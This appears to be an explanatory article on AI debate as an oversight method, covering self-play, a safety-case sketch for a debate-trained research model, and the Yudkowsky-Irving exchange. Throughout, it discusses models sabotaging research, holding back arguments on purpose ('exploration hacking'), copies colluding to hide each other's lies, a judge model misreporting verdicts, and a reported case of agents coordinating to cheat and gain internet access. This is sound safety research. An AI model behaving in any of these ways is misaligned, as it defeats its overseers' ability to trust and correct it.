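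The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. The ratings came from the same checker that supplied the reward, so some of the increase may reflect what that model tends to score highly. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human grading with repeated checks by these models, and experts who reviewed a sample found that the scores agreed well with their own.

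The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a rating of that assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the writer fully identified its flaws and 0 if the writer rated it perfect. With extensive searching and revision, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

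This isn't debate, because the verifier wasn't rewarded for defeating the writer and its training started from expert grades. But it suggests a remedy for Bob's bluffing, similar to the penalty that Wells and colleagues propose. The remedy depends on the checker being harder to fool than the judge. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, which is also the assumption behind debate.

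### Does self-play reach an equilibrium?

The theory describes debaters at equilibrium, and in 2018 Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would bring debaters close to it. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied when getting close to equilibrium is possible in games with as many moves as there are sentences.

They used a quantity called regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over many rounds by always making the single move that was best in hindsight. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their play, averaged over all the rounds, approaches an equilibrium.

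No player can try every sentence, so Chen and colleagues assume that each player has an "oracle", here a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. But a player who always makes that reply is predictable, and an opponent can exploit this. If the oracle adds random noise to its estimates before choosing, average regret after T rounds with N possible moves is at most about √(ln N ÷ T), ignoring constant factors. With 2<sup>100</sup> possible messages and rewards between 0 and 1, that expression is less than 0.01 after a million rounds.

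Real training differs from this result in two ways. First, a language model has no oracle to supply the best reply. It improves gradually from the arguments it happens to try, and may never find the best one. Second, the guarantee covers the average over the whole history of play, so the final version of the model may still be far from equilibrium. Two players can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever and still match the equilibrium on average by using each a third of the time. If debaters cycled between honesty and deception in the same way, a developer who kept the last version might end up with a deceptive one.

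Chen and colleagues also tested how noise affected 100 debates between copies of GPT-3.5, without training the models. Randomizing both the debaters' wording and the scores they received from the judge led to more correct verdicts, but the improvement was barely significant.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by making versions of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. A steady win rate in self-play doesn't mean that learning has stopped, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. Alice showed no clear improvement after about 40% of training, and Bob showed none after about 25%. There was also no clear sign of cycling, but the comparison covered only versions close together in training, so it could have missed slower cycles.

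The debaters may have plateaued before finding the best strategies. In a further experiment, the researchers trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. Debate falls short of training on known answers, perhaps partly because Bob can't always convince the judge even when he knows which solution is right.

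None of these mathematics experiments used the protocols with Stackelberg or dominant-strategy guarantees, so an equilibrium of their games need not be honest. Guan and Hou tried to train small models for prover-estimator debate, but they never got far enough to test the protocol's equilibrium.

### From mathematics to disputed questions

Mathematics problems have definite answers, and the judge in the Gemini experiments could solve most of them alone. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when a question has no definite answer. The judge's own opinions would also matter more. When Carro and colleagues assigned false beliefs to AI judges, debate rarely corrected the judges.

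In one respect, mathematics may make debate look worse than it is. The judge ruled only on Alice's final answer, so it might still have to solve the problem itself after Bob exposed an error in her reasoning. If the task were to write a sound research plan, a serious flaw would count directly against the plan.

Less encouragingly, Alice's reward rose much more on the training problems than on new ones when it was based on known answers, but the gap was smaller when an AI judge set it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick learned on a few badly judged questions could therefore work on many others.

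Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on disputed questions by training with small models and using a much stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of an answer key. This test would reveal mistakes that the stronger model can detect, but it would miss any that the stronger model and the judge both make.

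## Does honesty in debate make a model safe to rely on?

Even if a model learns through debate training that honest argument wins, its developer still has to decide whether to trust it with important work. One way to justify that decision is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a model trained through debate. They wrote it largely to find out which evidence is missing, and they don't think anyone could complete it with current techniques.

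The model in the sketch does AI research inside an AI company and is somewhat better at it than people. One copy answers staff questions and can't run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a research question that would take a person a week or two. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking data or hiding a bug in the code.

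This kind of sabotage is hard to spot. On Auditing Sabotage Bench, a test used by Yudelson and colleagues, people struggled to tell genuine research code from a subtly sabotaged version. Debate barely helped AI judges on this test. Teams of AI agents, with each agent looking for one specific kind of sabotage, beat a lone judge only by a margin that could be due to chance.

### Four claims

The safety case rests on four claims:

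| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The model has become good at the debate game | A proof that realistic debaters can reach an equilibrium, signs that training has converged, and grounds for thinking the model didn't hold back |
| Good play means that the model is honest | A proof about the protocol, and tests of how reliable human judgments are |
| The model stays about as honest in use | Proof that training continues, often enough and for every copy |
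| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take, and a calculation showing that the model can't take that many |

Buhl and colleagues define honesty narrowly, as giving correct answers. A model that answers correctly therefore counts as honest whatever its goals are, and one that is sincerely mistaken counts as dishonest. The argument puts a limit on how often the model is wrong but doesn't establish what its goals are.

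Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, argues in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that developers can't infer a model is safe just by testing it on as many cases as possible, because test sets can't cover every case in advance. The sketch therefore combines a theorem that every equilibrium of the game is honest with evidence that training has reached an equilibrium.

### Holding back in training

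If the debaters' rewards have stopped rising, they may have reached an equilibrium, or they may have settled on mediocre strategies that small changes don't improve, as Kenton and colleagues suspected of the debaters in their mathematics experiments. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that models arguing back and forth lose accuracy after a few turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours. Such models are far from the best possible play in a long debate.

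A model might also hold back arguments on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose a certain kind of counterargument would expose many related lies, and the model avoids using it so that people don't learn about it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries, so training never rewards the counterargument. The reward then levels off, just as it would at a real equilibrium.

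The safety case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. Nobody knows how to get one, but they suggest several places to start:

- Freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
- Have a trusted model write many arguments and pick the best. The improvement from picking gives a minimum for what a debater should be able to gain from more training.
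- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Look for structure in the model's weights suggesting that some missing training example would have an unusually large effect on its reward.
- Create models that hold back deliberately, and find out which training techniques force them to explore.

They strongly expect that a solution will require new ways of inspecting a model's internals. They are still hopeful, because "could this model have earned much more reward?" is a better-defined question than "is this model scheming?" They also assume that the model can't manipulate its training by using knowledge of how each update will change it. That assumption may be reasonable for a slightly superhuman model but would be harder to defend for a much stronger one.

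An exploration guarantee is useful only if the judge rewards the right things, because a debater that explores thoroughly will find any lies that reliably persuade the judge.

### Could the two debaters cooperate?

Zero-sum scoring is supposed to prevent the debaters from cooperating. But when one model plays both sides, its total reward is the same whoever wins. Two copies that agree to ignore each other's lies lose nothing on average. They would have a reason to do this if they cared about something besides the score, such as keeping people from learning a particular fact.

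The copies might not even need to communicate, because each could reason that the other, being the same model in the same position, will make the same choice. This is sometimes called acausal coordination. Buhl and colleagues mention it as a way for separate runs of the research agent to work together, even if staff erase everything between runs.

Training discourages this kind of cooperation. If Bob exposes one of Alice's lies in even one debate out of a thousand, he earns an unusually high reward, and training makes him do it more often. The cooperation can last only if both copies almost never break it. This amounts to exploration hacking by both copies at once, so a good enough exploration guarantee would rule it out too.

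Some of the proposed tests assume an opponent that is trying its best. Freezing Alice and training Bob reveals little if Bob is also holding back. An opponent from a different family of models might be less likely to cooperate with Alice, but the sketch's intended protocol, prover-estimator debate, assumes that both debaters have the same heuristics.

In an update on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of AI agents that coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents could evidently communicate, since they argued with one another and chose leaders, but the account doesn't describe them competing for a zero-sum reward. It is therefore evidence that models can coordinate against their developers' wishes, but weaker evidence that opponents in a debate would.

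### From good play to correct answers

The second claim is hard to test directly, because developers would use debate on questions whose answers they can't check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, impractical to run, in which the debaters write out every possible argument and reply, and judges rule on every branch. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are nearly always true.

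The link between debate and the full procedure has to be proved mathematically, and obfuscated arguments are the main obstacle. Prover-estimator debate is meant to overcome this obstacle, but only for stable arguments.

It is less clear whether the full procedure would find the truth. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail without being able to defend that view step by step. More worryingly, some false claims might survive even if judges examined every branch. Alice could use a word in different senses in different branches, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Judges who see only the ends of the branches would miss the switch. Cross-examination can catch it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, and combining the two is an open problem.

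The procedure also relies on the people who judge the final subclaims. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but mistakes in a consistent direction won't. If judges accept 40% of true claims and 60% of false ones on some kind of question, training favors false claims on those questions, and more training makes the model give wrong answers more consistently.

Researchers could support the claim that such errors are rare by running trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where they can check the verdicts. But people may make different mistakes when judging research plans, where there is no answer key and researchers can only look for biases they already know about. It is also unclear how rare the errors would have to be. In both studies of judges with false beliefs, most of those who started out wrong were still wrong after the debate.

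Limiting the model to questions about AI research, with no value judgments, should avoid many moral and emotional biases, but not ordinary mistakes in reasoning. Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, or letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. A blocking rule would need safeguards, since a dishonest debater would try to block true claims that hurt its case. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

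### Continued training during use

A model that was honest in training may behave differently on new kinds of tasks. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions properly, but it readily wrote racist poems. A more capable model might also fake good behavior in training and drop it later.

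The sketch proposes that the developer keep training the model. Debates assess every answer and action, on questions such as whether an action is the right next step in the research. After every k decisions, the developer updates the model using the results. If the debates still work, dishonesty therefore remains as poor a strategy as it was in the initial training.

This makes sense only if the developer can afford the mistakes that occur before the next update. If one decision can cost at most D, then k decisions can cost at most D × k, which has to be small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues call such a setting "low-stakes", following Paul Christiano. After T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned model is at most about

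D × k × √T + D × ε × T

ignoring constant factors, where ε is the share of answers that are still wrong at the end of training. The left-hand part is the cost of adapting to new situations, and the right-hand part is the cost of errors that training can't remove.

Suppose D is 1, the developer updates the model after every 10 decisions, and ε is 1%. After 10,000 decisions, the loss from adapting is about 1,000 and the loss from permanent errors is 100. After 100 million decisions, the loss from adapting is 100,000 and the loss from permanent errors is 1 million. Over long use, the model's safety depends mostly on how accurate debate made it in the first place.

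If a single mistake could be catastrophic, the next update would come too late. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the approach by having debates assess many possible actions before the model takes any of them, but don't expect this to be enough by itself. They see more promise in using early, carefully contained models for the alignment research that later, more dangerous models would require.

### How many errors are too many?

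Developers wouldn't know which errors debate had missed, so for the fourth claim they assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible and that all of them serve a single plan. They then estimate how many bad actions the plan would need and show that the model can't take that many in one run.

Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, successful sabotage takes 30 bad ones, and the model's error rate is 1%. The model would make about ten errors per run on average. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run would be less than one in a million.

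A scheming model's errors wouldn't be independent, however. At the same rate, 100 runs contain about 1,000 errors, enough to make every action in one run bad. The model could choose that run by waiting for an unusual question, without passing messages between runs. The error limit would therefore have to hold within each run, not just on average across many runs. Buhl and colleagues also note that small errors in separate runs could add up if the runs coordinate. Resetting the datacentre is meant to make such coordination harder.

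The developer also checks the finished paper by training a version of the model to assess it and holding several debates about whether it contains false claims. The developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently had a 20% chance of missing a serious falsehood, five debates would all miss it only about once in 3,000 cases, but the extra debates wouldn't help if the misses all came from the same human blind spot.

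Debates about false claims may also miss a paper that misleads using only true statements. Holland and colleagues argue more generally that a debater can win honestly and still choose which true arguments to make in order to pursue other ends. Buhl and colleagues hope that debates about each action the agent takes while preparing the paper would catch some of this, but they accept that other methods might be necessary.

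### Does the opponent break the circle?

Training a model to be honest seems circular. The developer has to notice when the model lies to avoid rewarding the lie. If people can't notice, they need help from another AI, and that AI has to be honest too.

Debate avoids this circularity because Bob doesn't have to be honest to help. He earns a reward for exposing Alice's lies. But this works only if Bob looks for the flaw in her argument and can find it, and obfuscated arguments are designed to prevent him from finding it.

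Without an exploration guarantee, it is difficult to establish whether the model is trying. If the evidence for that guarantee were another model's opinion, the developer would have to trust that model, and the argument would be circular again. Buhl and colleagues mostly avoid this by proposing to measure rewards or examine weights. Some of their proposals do use other models, but in one of them the trusted model could be a weaker one that is easier for people to check.

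The same circularity arises with the judge. The model that stands in for human judges in most debates might deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that it isn't capable of this by testing its ability to deceive and to plan in its own interest. They don't know whether this argument would hold for a sufficiently capable judge. A less capable judge would be easier to trust, but debaters could fool it more easily. The developer could compare some of the model's verdicts with those of real people, but might not catch a model that rarely misreported them.

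Irving told 80,000 Hours that all methods in which models help supervise their successors face a similar difficulty. If a perfect superintelligent model could go back in time and supervise its own training, the training would go well, but the weaker and less trustworthy models come first. Debate also has to start with these models. Bob can improve along with Alice, but if both are already holding back when people can no longer check them, self-play gives them no new reason to stop.

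Debate removes the need for a trustworthy critic, which is an improvement over asking one AI whether another is lying. But developers would still need evidence about the critic's motives, or at least about how hard it is trying to win.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving discussed these problems for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gustaf published a written version, *Transcript* (2026). The two men began by naming beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI. Irving, by then chief scientist of the alignment research organization Resolution, signaled strong disagreement.

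Yudkowsky has long argued that sufficiently intelligent AI systems could reason about one another well enough to act as one, whatever game people made them play. This is his best-known objection to setting AI systems against each other. A possible reply, based on the safety case, is that training rewards any copy that stops cooperating, and that developers would use debate on models that are only slightly superhuman. This reply is somewhat persuasive for early models, but it depends on an exploration guarantee that nobody has, and it doesn't cover the far more capable systems that worry Yudkowsky most.

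Irving sees reason for optimism because researchers can study how oversight might fail before superintelligence exists. He told 80,000 Hours that they can describe a superintelligent debater mathematically, or design a small experiment around one expected obstacle, and work out which protocols fail. Researchers discovered obfuscated arguments this way, through debates between people, years before any AI could produce them reliably. Resolution hopes to show AI companies which methods fail and which don't.

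Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions, though, so a proof that some protocol works wouldn't fully answer it. Companies would also have to adopt the protocol, test its assumptions honestly, and stop if the tests failed. Irving shares some of this concern. He told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development had already passed, and that no oversight method in use definitely works at scale. He also said that the companies' mixture of training, oversight and monitoring could work, but it looked "very dicey".

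Paul Christiano, who proposed debate with Irving and Amodei in 2018, is also cautious. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves work out how to do it, which would require people to know whether they could trust those systems' research.
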